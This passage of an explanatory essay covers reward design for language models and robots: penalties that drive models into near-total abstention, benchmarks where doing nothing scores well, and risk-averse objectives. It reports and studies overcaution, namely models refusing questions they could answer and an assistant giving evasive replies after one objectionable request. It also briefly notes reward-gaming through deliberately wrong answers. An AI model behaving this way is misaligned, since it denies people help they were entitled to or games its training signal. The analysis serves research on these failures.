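The total penalty for refusing everything is also small. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, it is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. Typical values of β lie between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty is at most 0.11 points per question. In the example, refusing everything raises the score by 0.77 points per question.

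The proof needs three conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- A shared internal signal of limited range must control the decision to answer, so that a change made for hard questions also affects easy ones.
- Abstaining must be a response that the model can choose during training.

In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. For instance, if each question had its own setting, the model would approach the correct threshold as β became small.

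A developer watching the training score could easily miss the problem. In the example, the score would climb from −0.77 towards 0, which looks like steady progress, but the best policy scores 0.375. The model can eventually start learning again because it still answers a few questions and favours the easy ones, but the theory predicts that this may take extremely long.

The first condition may help explain KARL's results. Before training, both of its models were wrong more often than right, so under a penalty of 1, answering every question lost points. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's accuracy to 56.3%, above the 50% break-even point, but raised Qwen's only to 37%. Qwen is also the model that ended up abstaining on 83% of questions under the three-way reward.

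### Group normalisation moves the threshold to one half

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, causes another problem once answers become rare. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer. A right answer scores 1 and has an advantage of 2.65 after the division, while a wrong answer scores −4 and has an advantage of −2.65. The division cancels the size of the penalty because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation.

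Training then encourages answering whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong, so the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.8. In ten such groups for a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the seven right answers and three wrong ones have a total advantage of about +10.6, which encourages answering. Without the division, the total is −4.4, which discourages answering, as the penalty should when each answer loses half a point on average.

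Che and colleagues checked this by training a small answer-or-abstain component on top of a fixed model. Once answers were rare enough, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all had the same effect. This should begin at an answer rate of about one divided by the group size, so enlarging the groups from 64 to 256 should lower that rate by a factor of 4. In the experiment, it fell by a factor of 3.8.

A penalty of 1 already implies a threshold of 0.5, so this distortion can't explain the excess caution in KARL's three-way models. Discarding groups in which every response has the same score, as some training methods do, doesn't help either. This makes each update larger, but each update requires correspondingly more samples.

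### Silence on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues then trained full language models on short factual questions, choosing the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. They restricted the model's first word to two choices, answer or refuse, so they could read off the exact probability of each. To rule out normalisation as the cause, they used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

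In all three training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B almost stopped answering 500 questions that it could answer well. Its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and was below 0.00003 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

A control experiment removed only the reward signal from the hard questions. The model's median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000 throughout. This is strong evidence that losses on hard questions caused the model to stop answering easy ones in the main experiment. At the end of the main experiment, the measured push from the reward was zero and the pull towards the original model was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

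A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although the model initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer correctly. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, much longer than a developer with a smaller budget would have kept training. The median then recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the recovery was uneven, and the mean reached only 0.65.

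The researchers built these mixtures to satisfy the first condition, used two models from the same family, and didn't test refusals written in free text. The experiments therefore show that the collapse can happen quickly in a real language model, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Always answer, and decide later

The proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c, its estimated chance of being right. Its reward is

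α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α (alpha) is a weight above 1. When somebody uses the model, a separate rule shows the answer only if c is above the chosen threshold. The user can then change the threshold without retraining the model.

The squared term rewards honest confidence. If the chance of being right is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average from that part of the reward, and reporting 1 earns 0.70. But the squared term alone would encourage deliberately wrong answers to hard questions. A model with a 0.3 chance of being right would earn 0.79 on average by reporting 0.3, but 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Setting α to 2 fixes this, because the honest attempt then earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1.

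With this reward, the 1.5B model's confidence cleared the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model cleared the threshold on 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. Both learned from the same mixture of questions that had previously led them to stop answering. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that a model could learn to state it reliably in words.

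### Other ways to teach a model when to answer

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) let models abstain and train a separate model for each penalty for wrong answers. On logic puzzles, penalties of 1 to 5 reduced wrong answers from about 15% to under 2%, and the models abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around training step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and didn't recover.

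On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised its abstentions from almost none to 34%. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the model has at least a 91% chance of being right. The model trained without a penalty was right 88.6% of the time, so answering everything at that accuracy would have lost points, but the model trained with the penalty didn't collapse. Che and colleagues' first condition therefore isn't enough by itself to cause collapse. The training method also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty kept its effect.

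In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the three-way reward but add 1 − 2a to the advantage of abstaining after normalisation, where a is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. This adds 0.67 if one attempt in six succeeds and subtracts 0.67 if five in six do. When every attempt fails, it adds a full point, so the method strengthens the push towards abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. It beat the plain three-way reward on only 17 of 31 test sets, with one training run for each method.

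Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, so a single model that adjusts to a penalty in its prompt would be more practical. Mohamadi and colleagues found that such a model responded only weakly to the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes an earlier failure of this kind to normalisation. It reports that most groups contained only one or two different scores. The model learns nothing from a group with one score, and in a group with two, the division used in normalisation removes all information about the penalty's size.

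He and colleagues dropped the division, but questions with high targets then dominated training, because a target of 0.9, for example, implies a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a question with target t by a factor that shrank gradually during training from 1 to 1 − t. At a target of 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers ended at 0.1 and −0.9. The factor doesn't change the answer threshold because it applies to every outcome.

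As the target accuracy rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, although at 0.9 its accuracy was still nine points too low. The result also shows that a model can learn to abstain during training without collapsing into abstaining on every question.

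### Do models follow a scoring rule in the prompt?

Without special training, models mostly don't follow a stated scoring rule. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. Even when the penalty was 100, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

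A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Offering the models a way to abstain affected them far more than changing the penalty for an error.

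Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the threshold because they lacked good estimates of how likely they were to be right. The test gave them a candidate answer with its probability of being correct, and asked whether they would give that answer or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models did much better on this test, but their abstentions on real questions still barely changed with the threshold.

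Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, as Che and colleagues recommend. Each model estimated the chance that its answer was correct, and Moon corrected these estimates using questions with known answers. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, this method answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions. It clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but the results were closer at the higher thresholds. When Moon corrected the estimates on one set of questions and applied them to a harder set, the method fell below the "I abstain" line at 0.75. An outside threshold controls how often the model answers, but the answers are reliable only if the corrected estimates are accurate for the questions people ask.

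### Agents that do nothing, and assistants that refuse

Language models increasingly work as agents that take actions such as changing a booking, and an agent can sometimes earn full marks by doing nothing. Tau-bench tests a model as a customer-service agent for a simulated airline or shop. It compares the company's database at the end of the task with the correct one. Some customers ask for things that company rules forbid, and in those cases the database should stay unchanged. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

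On the airline benchmark, an agent that can't tell which requests to turn down needs a success rate above p* = 0.38 for acting to score better than doing nothing. This threshold is the same even if every failure cancels somebody's flight, because the benchmark scores harmful and harmless failures alike. If it deducted 4 points for each of those harmful failures instead of 0, the threshold would be about 0.88.

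Coding benchmarks often have the same gap. In SWE-bench, a program runs tests on the model's repair and records a pass or a fail. An agent that reports that it can't find the fault scores zero, the same as one that breaks something else. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding stated penalties to such benchmarks. An agent that admitted failure would then score higher than one that submitted a bad repair, but a single penalty would still be the same for a failed test and a deleted database.

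Safety training can produce the opposite error. If a reward function penalises harmful responses and gives nothing for helpful ones, refusing every request earns the highest possible reward, just as parking does for a car whose reward function only penalises collisions. Human ratings can have the same effect. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, reported that an earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributed this to the people who compared the assistant's responses, because they had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

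A model trained to abstain on one kind of question can also abstain more on others. After three-way training on factual questions, KARL's Llama model abstained on 28.1% of a set of reasoning problems, up from 2.1%, and its accuracy on them fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. Another method in the same comparison used no reward and instead retrained Llama on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to questions it seemed unsure of. The model then abstained on 87.8% of a set of school science questions, though it had answered 81.7% of them correctly before the retraining.

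As with the robot and the clinic's medicine, a score of zero for refusing leaves out the downside of refusing. Suppose a nurse asks about the lethal dose of a drug, and 2% of such requests come from people who intend harm. Answering a legitimate request scores 1, and answering a harmful one scores −60. Answering averages 0.98 − 1.20 = −0.22, so if every refusal scores zero, the model should refuse. If refusing a legitimate request scores −0.5 instead, refusing averages −0.49 and the model should answer.

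## Is expected return the wrong objective, or are only the numbers wrong?

Giving a negative score to refusing the nurse changes the model's best choice, just as the courier's bill changed the medicine robot's. Both repairs correct only a number and keep the rule of choosing the policy with the highest expected return. Some researchers would change the rule instead, so that an agent gives extra weight to its worst outcomes or keeps the chance of disaster below a limit.

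A single choice is enough to compare these proposals. The parcel robot can stay on its dock, which is worth 0, or attempt a delivery, which earns 10 with probability 0.99 and ends in a crash worth −100 with probability 0.01. The expected return of the attempt is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so under the usual rule of maximizing expected return, the robot sets out. Suppose its owners would prefer that it stay on the dock.

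### The case for better numbers

If the owners' preferences among gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, then outcomes can be assigned numbers whose averages agree with every choice the owners would make. Their wish to keep the robot at home then means that they consider a crash worse than −100, not that averaging is wrong. The two options break even when a crash scores −990, so if it scores −1,000, the attempt averages −0.1 and the robot stays on its dock.

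On this view, a separate penalty for risk can make a robot too cautious. If the designer has already set the reward for a crash at −1,000 because the owners dread it that much, an extra penalty counts the dread twice. The robot would then stay at home even if it were safe enough for its owners.

This argument depends on the four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses them and the criticisms of them. In the table, A, B and C are gambles, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise.

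| Condition | What it requires | Who rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A | people who think that some goods, such as justice and mercy, have no common measure |
| Transitivity | if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | few people |
| Independence | A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any p above 0 and below 1 | people who want a limit on risk, or extra weight on the worst outcomes |
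| Continuity | if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | people who put safety strictly first |

Economists have built theories that drop some of these conditions. Melvin Hausner's 1953 theory drops continuity, and Robert Aumann's 1962 theory drops completeness.

Independence matters most for risk. Suppose the depot is closed on some mornings, and on those mornings the robot stays put whatever its owners want. Independence requires that the chance of a closure not affect what the owners want the robot to do when the depot is open. Several popular risk-averse objectives violate this requirement, though it sounds hard to deny.

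Psychologists have also shown that people's choices often break the conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that what people want is separate from how they behave while pursuing it. This reply is fair when a designer can think about the goal at leisure, but less convincing when the designer learns the reward numbers from people's quick choices between gambles.

### When adding up steps is not enough

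Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives one number to each whole trajectory. A reward function has to build that number from separate steps, which isn't always possible.

Suppose the robot passes two junctions, and at each it can keep left or right. Pedestrians can predict the robot more easily if it stays on one side, so its owners accept left–left and right–right but not left–right or right–left. Let the first junction's rewards be a for left and b for right, and the second's be c for left and d for right. The two good trips are then worth a + c and b + d, and the two bad ones a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the two good trips can't both be worth more than the two bad ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d equally in both pairs.

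A utility function for whole trips can express the owners' preferences by giving 1 to each good trip and 0 to each bad one. These preferences are consistent, but no choice of a, b, c and d expresses them.

This example follows one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where an agent must choose a different action in each of two situations. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on what came before. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, whether the designer describes the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

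To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small made-up environments, 200 sets at a time. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but the designer must supply the environment's exact rules and the full set of acceptable policies.

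A defender of the usual rule can answer that the owners need only one of the good trips, such as left–left, and that rewarding left at both junctions is enough to get it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* confirms that for any single policy without randomness or memory, some reward function makes that policy the best one. The paper still judges a reward function by its whole ranking of policies, because learners rarely find the best policy in a complicated world. A reward function with the right best policy may still rank a reckless policy second, above a careful one.

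### Why caution about totals needs a memory

The same difficulty arises with risk. Suppose the robot attempts one delivery in the morning and one in the afternoon, and its owners value a day with no successes at 0, one success at 10 and two successes at 15. The owners are risk-averse, since they would prefer one certain success to an even chance of two or none. To match their values, a successful afternoon delivery would have to earn 5 after a successful morning and 10 after a failed one. A Markov reward gives the same amount in both cases if the robot's state in the afternoon doesn't include whether the morning delivery succeeded.

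*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two reward functions that rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. A designer therefore can't write a second reward function whose returns are, say, the logarithms of the first one's returns.

Because the theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, it leaves an exception for environments where each situation can arise in only one way, like the branches of a tree. There, the designer can give each ending any value. The robot's single choice on the dock is such a case, so changing the crash's value from −100 to −1,000 is enough. But the designer needs to know the environment in detail, and the same numbers may encourage different behaviour elsewhere.

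Giving the agent a memory removes the difficulty. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each step as the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory. After a successful morning, the afternoon's delivery earns the correct reward, 15 − 10 = 5. A robot that remembers which side it chose at the first junction can earn 1 for staying on that side at the second.

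But the agent may then need to remember everything. With 30 junctions and two choices at each, there are about a billion possible histories, so a learner would hardly ever meet the same one twice. Often a summary is enough, such as the last side chosen. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a single number to the agent's situation, a running total of its past rewards adjusted for discounting. They show that this is enough for many objectives that depend only on how the returns are distributed, including expected utilities of the return and the average of the worst outcomes. The total wouldn't help at the junctions, because the owners there care about the route instead.

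Bowling and colleagues also prove when an agent can do without a memory. If the discount factor may vary from step to step, a Markov reward can express a person's preferences exactly when they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth. Without discounting, the fifth condition is that if two futures are equally likely and an extra step will come before one of them, the person must not care which one. The owners at the junctions do care, because keeping left at the first junction should come before keeping left at the second.

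The result also depends on how a preference between policies relates to a preference between outcomes. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe Bowling and colleagues' way of relating the two as natural but only one of several. They compare rewards to words in a language, and the preferences that rewards stand for to the meanings of those words.

### Five other objectives

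Some objectives can't be written as the average of any utility, even one that covers whole trajectories. Researchers usually choose from the five objectives below, and only exponential utility is such an average. In the formulas, E is the average, Var is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and P is a probability.

- Mean minus variance maximises E[G] − λ Var(G), where λ sets the dislike of spread.
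- Exponential utility maximises E[−e^(−aG)], where a larger a means more caution.
- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share α of the returns.
- A cap on catastrophe maximises E[G] among the policies for which P(crash) ≤ δ.
- Strict priority of safety picks the policy with the lowest P(crash), and compares E[G] only to break ties.

The next table applies them to the choice on the dock. The settings in the second column are only examples.

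| Objective | Setting | Idle | Attempt | Choice | The robot sets out if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected return | none | 0 | 8.9 | set out | always, with these rewards |
| Mean minus variance | λ = 0.1 | 0 | −3.1 | idle | λ is below 0.074 |
| Exponential utility | a = 0.05 | −1 | −2.08 | idle | a is below about 0.034 |
| CVaR | α = 5% | 0 | −12 | idle | α is above 11% |
| Cap on every trip | δ = 0.1% | meets the cap | breaks the cap | idle | δ is 1% or more |
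| Strict priority | none | no risk | 1% risk | idle | never |

The worst 5% of attempts are the 1% that crash and 4% that succeed, so their average return is (1 × (−100) + 4 × 10) / 5 = −12. The worst 1% are all crashes, so their average return is −100.

All of these objectives except strict priority can be tuned so that the robot sets out, so a designer who switches to one of them still has to choose a number. Under the 5% average, the robot sets out once it crashes less than once in 220 trips. Ordinary expected return with a crash penalty of 2,190 produces the same threshold. For this one decision by the robot, the risk-averse objective is equivalent to a harsher penalty, and a designer who picks 5% out of habit is guessing as much as one who picks −100.

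A cautious objective doesn't necessarily make up for a badly wrong penalty. The site described at the start would accept at most one crash in 100,000 trips, but its first designer set the penalty at 50. With that penalty, a robot that maximises its average return over the worst 5% of trips would set out if it crashed less than once in 120 trips. To match the site's standard, the designer would have to lower α from 5% to 0.006%, a figure they could calculate only if they already knew the standard.

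### What can go wrong with each

The variance penalty applies to unexpectedly high returns as well as low ones. With λ at 0.1, an even chance of 30 or nothing scores 15 − 22.5 = −7.5, so the robot turns down a gamble in which it can't lose. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and can then take either 0 or 1. If λ is above 2, the best policy is to take 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1. The agent gives up a point half the time so that its total is always 1. It has to remember what it first received, so no Markov reward that ignores the first draw can produce this behaviour.

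Exponential utility meets all four of the original conditions. For this choice, it has the same effect as setting the crash's reward to about −3,700 while leaving success at 10 and idling at 0. Someone who wants to keep maximizing expected return can therefore use it as one way to calculate better rewards.

CVaR counts only losses that matter, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) calls it a gold standard in banking regulation. But it can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose that on 96 mornings in 100 the robot gets an easy job worth a guaranteed 20, and on the other four it faces the choice above. Before it knows which kind of morning it is, it compares two plans. If it plans to idle on the hard mornings, the worst 5% of its returns average 4. Attempting the delivery is the better plan, with an average of 11.1, because most hard mornings then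 bring in 10 instead of 0. But once a hard morning arrives, the robot recalculates. The worst 5% of returns from attempting now average −12, compared with 0 for idling, so it stays on its dock.

This violates independence, since the easy mornings should not affect what the robot does on a hard one. Expected return never leads to such a reversal. To follow its original plan, the robot would have to keep judging its choices by the odds it faced at the start. One approach adds the current risk level to the agent's state and trains a single policy for every starting level. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* proves that in some environments no such policy is the best at all levels.

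Giving safety strict priority over deliveries produces the most extreme timidity. Any attempt with a one in a billion chance of a crash ranks below idling, however much good it would do, which violates continuity. Owners who say that safety comes first usually mean a cap instead, where deliveries count once the risk of a crash is low enough.

### Idling meets every cap

A cap on crashes rules out dangerous policies, but a robot can meet any cap by never leaving its dock. For the robot to do any work, some available policy has to deliver parcels within the cap, that policy has to earn more reward than idling, and the robot has to find it during training.

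In the example, crossing the road is too risky under a cap of 0.1%. If the robot can also use the underpass, which always gets it there but makes it late, for a reward of 8, the best policy within the cap is to take the underpass. Without the underpass, the robot stays on its dock, however large the reward for delivery is. The owners could add a second requirement that idling fails, such as a delivery on at least 95% of mornings. If the robot isn't safe enough for any policy to meet both requirements, the designer learns that it isn't ready.

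A designer also has to decide what the cap covers. Suppose it applies to the average morning, and the robot may decide at random whether to go. It can then attempt the delivery on one morning in ten. Its chance of a crash on an average morning is 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%, which just meets the cap, and its expected return is 0.89, which is higher than for idling. But each trip it attempts still has a 1% chance of a crash. If the owners want every trip to be safe, the cap must apply to each trip, as it does in the table.

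No crash penalty would make this policy of attempting one trip in ten better than every other policy. If the designer adds a further penalty k for each crash, an attempt is worth 8.9 − 0.01k. The robot should go every morning if k is below 890 and never if it is above 890. At exactly 890, it makes no difference how often the robot goes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that a single reward function can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A cap doesn't amount to one, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the cap.

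*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and shows why even a utility function for whole trajectories can't express a threshold. One test case requires only that a certain trajectory happen at least half the time, with no added value for exceeding that. A policy's average utility rises or falls in a straight line as the trajectory becomes more likely, but the threshold needs a score that stays flat, jumps at one half and stays flat again.

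The fact that no utility function can express a cap on risk can count against caps as well as against utilities. Subramani and colleagues point out that, when only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of gambles that no utility function can express must violate independence or continuity, and they wonder whether such objectives offer much benefit. Under a cap of 1%, a robot with a 0.99% chance of crashing may set out for a trivial errand, while one with a 1.01% chance may not set out to save a life. The best defence of a cap is practical, since owners can often say that they accept one crash in 100,000 trips, but few could say how many deliveries one injury is worth.

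Subramani and colleagues also find that each of several practical formats can express something the others can't. They suspect that no method can efficiently optimise the most expressive formats in general, so a designer who wanted more flexibility would have to accept harder training.

Researchers also combine a cap with CVaR. The objective in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is to maximise the expected return while keeping the average of the worst costs below a limit. Because costs are separate from rewards, successful deliveries can't make up for crashes. Suppose a crash has a cost of 100, nothing else has a cost, and the robot crashes once in 100 attempts. The worst 5% of attempts then have an average cost of 20. With a limit of 10, the robot would have to halve its crash rate to one in 200 before it could set out. Some methods for such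 problems adjust the penalty weight on the cost during training, raising it while the policy is over the limit and lowering it when the policy is under.

### Does risk-averse training work?

An objective that favours careful work can still produce an agent that does no work, because the objective makes learning harder. The usual method for CVaR runs the current policy many times, keeps the worst fraction α of the runs and discards the rest. With 20 runs and α at 10%, the agent learns from two. It rarely learns from a run that went well, a problem researchers call blindness to success. If the two worst runs have the same score, it learns nothing, much like a language model whose sampled responses are all abstentions.

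*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) tested a remedy in a small maze. Each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is worth 10. The shortest route crosses a red square whose reward also averages −1 but has a standard deviation of 30. A longer route avoids that square. The short route has the higher expected return, but the long one has the higher average over the worst 10% of returns.

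The usual CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy in the maze. Luo and Delage attribute this to early runs in which the worst scores were all alike. Their method adds a second training signal, based on estimates of the return distribution, which lets the agent learn from every run. With this signal, the agent quickly settled on the long, safe route.

An earlier remedy, *Return Capping* (2025), keeps all the runs but treats any return above a chosen ceiling as equal to the ceiling. It improved on the usual method in several environments, although some results were sensitive to the lowest ceiling allowed. In Luo and Delage's maze it learned to reach the goal, but didn't settle on the safe route in every training run. If the designer knows the right ceiling in advance, this method maximises an ordinary expected utility, in which any return beyond the ceiling adds no further utility.

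Luo and Delage also changed Lunar Lander so that landing on the right half of the ground added a random bonus or penalty that averaged zero. Only their method learned to land on the left nearly every time, and it also earned high returns. In a pole-balancing task with a similar noisy region, the usual CVaR method learned slowly but did avoid the noise.

These results show that risk-averse training needn't produce an agent that does nothing, but they are weaker evidence about cases where the risk is a disaster. The noise in Lunar Lander and the balancing task averages zero, so an agent gives up nothing by avoiding it, and the detour in the maze adds only some extra steps. The parcel robot has to give up a likely 10 to avoid an unlikely −100, which is a harder trade. Luo and Delage also left out two standard simulated robots because policies could earn high returns while wandering near the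 start, which made it unclear what would count as caution.

In an older experiment that did involve crashes, *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car on a racetrack. Several neural networks estimated the value of each action, and the car favoured actions with a high average estimate and little disagreement among the networks. A second agent, the adversary, took over the controls at intervals and tried to make the car crash. After training, the car crashed substantially less than cars trained without an adversary.

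Much of the improvement may have come from the adversary, which exposed the car to dangers it would seldom have met otherwise. Disagreement among networks also differs from the variance of the return. If all the networks have learned that an action causes a crash one time in a hundred, their predictions match, and the car treats the action as carrying no extra risk. The adversary could also cause paralysis. When it was active from the start of training, the car couldn't earn any reward, so the researchers let the car learn to drive first.

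## How can a designer find the fault and correct it?

Whichever objective a designer chooses, simple arithmetic can catch many bad reward values before training begins. Suppose a warehouse robot carries bins 40 metres from the shelves to a packing station, at one metre per second, along aisles that people also use. Its first reward function gives 0.5 for each metre of progress and 10 for a delivery. It subtracts 0.1 for each second and 15 for hitting somebody. An episode ends with a delivery, a collision or a two-minute time limit.

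### Working through the warehouse robot

The designer starts by writing down a success, an idle trajectory and a failure, and adds up the rewards for each.

| Trajectory | Sum | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivers the bin after 40 seconds | 20 + 10 − 4 | 26 |
| Stays at the shelves for two minutes | −12 | −12 |
| Hits somebody halfway, after 20 seconds | 10 − 2 − 15 | −7 |

Hitting somebody scores 5 points more than staying put, the same error that the audit found in most of the driving rewards it examined. Whether the error shows up depends on the trip duration and distance the designer assumes. With a one-minute limit, idling would score −6 and the order of the two outcomes would look right. On an 80-metre route, a collision halfway would score 1. The designer should therefore use the durations and distances of the robot's real trips.

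Raising the collision penalty from 15 to 21 would lower the total reward for a crash to −13, just below the total for idling. But p* would then be only 1/39, or about 0.03, so the robot would still set out even if it hit somebody on 97 trips in 100.

It is better to work out the rewards again from the outcomes. The progress reward only guides learning, so the designer removes it from the objective and, if the robot needs guidance, adds a potential-based version separately. For example, if a trip uses 10 cents' worth of electricity and wear, a success is worth −0.10. If the robot stays put and a worker spends $2 of paid time fetching the bin, idling is worth −2. The bin reaches the packers either way, so its value cancels out.

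The designer still has to set the value of a collision. To do so, the designer asks the people affected what risk they would accept, including both those who walk the aisles and those who own the robot. One collision in 200,000 trips is easier to picture as one every 400 days, at 500 trips a day. Suppose that is the most they would accept. Then 199,999 successes should make up for one collision. Each success is $1.90 better than idling, so a collision has to be 199,999 × $1.90, or about $380,000, worse than idling.

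A separate penalty for repairs would now count them twice, because the answer people gave already covers everything a collision involves. Knox and colleagues warn of the same overlap for cars, where a collision penalty and a repair bill can both include the damage to the vehicle.

The last step is to repeat the calculation with the settings used in training. The table assumes that the $2 for idling is applied when the time limit runs out.

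| Time step and discount factor | Success | Idle | Crash | Most collisions at which setting out is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no discounting | −0.10 | −2.00 | −380,000 | 1 in 200,000 trips |
| 1 second, 0.99 | −0.07 | −0.60 | −310,800 | 1 in 584,000 trips |
| 0.1 seconds, 0.99 | −0.0018 | −0.00001 | −50,900 | none |
| 0.1 seconds, 0.9999 | −0.096 | −1.77 | −372,500 | 1 in 222,000 trips |

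With the second row's settings, a robot that hits somebody once in 300,000 trips would stay parked, although everyone has agreed that it is safe enough. With the third row's, idling scores higher than certain success because the penalty for idling comes 1,200 steps later and discounting reduces it to almost nothing. The designer could use the fourth row's settings or remove discounting from the objective. A robot that is just beginning to learn may need a collision penalty that starts lower and rises during training.

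This procedure needs no training runs, but it can only find faults in trajectories that somebody thought to write down. For example, the designer won't check the return for a robot that stops in front of a fire exit unless somebody lists that trajectory.

### Putting a price on outcomes

The warehouse example used dollars because a reward function often has to combine outcomes measured in different units. For driving, these include fuel, time, comfort, injuries and broken laws. Even the penalties for breaking the law vary in kind, from fines to lost time and prison. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, as the expected change in net profit for everyone the trip affects. They knew of no driving research that had used such an objective.

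Governments already use the value of a statistical life to put a price on death, which seems the hardest outcome to price. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission defines this value as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, but that isn't the price at which anyone would agree to die.

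Knox and colleagues cite a US value of a statistical life of $11.6 million for 2020. The table of yearly values accompanying the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes.

The designer can use this figure to check the $380,000. Suppose one collision in 10,000 is fatal, and treatment and lost work cost $5,000 per collision on average. A collision then costs $1,420 for the risk of death plus $5,000, or $6,420, and setting out is worthwhile if no more than about one trip in 3,400 ends in a collision. That is nearly 60 times as many collisions as the people in the warehouse said they would accept, and the designer can ask them why. The $5,000 may leave out pain and fear, or the workers may object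 to bearing a risk so that the company can save $1.90, an objection that can't be represented in a sum of everybody's gains and losses.

Many people object to putting a price on health and life at all, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) observes. The firm adds that the Clean Air Act directs the US Environmental Protection Agency to write air pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars.

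The US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped calculating the dollar value of lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considers its past figures too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). ABC News (2026) reports that the agency's head said it would still consider lives saved. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told Newsday that the change would undermine the rationale for health and safety rules, and described it as using a value of zero. A reward function that leaves out a harm also gives that harm a value of zero.

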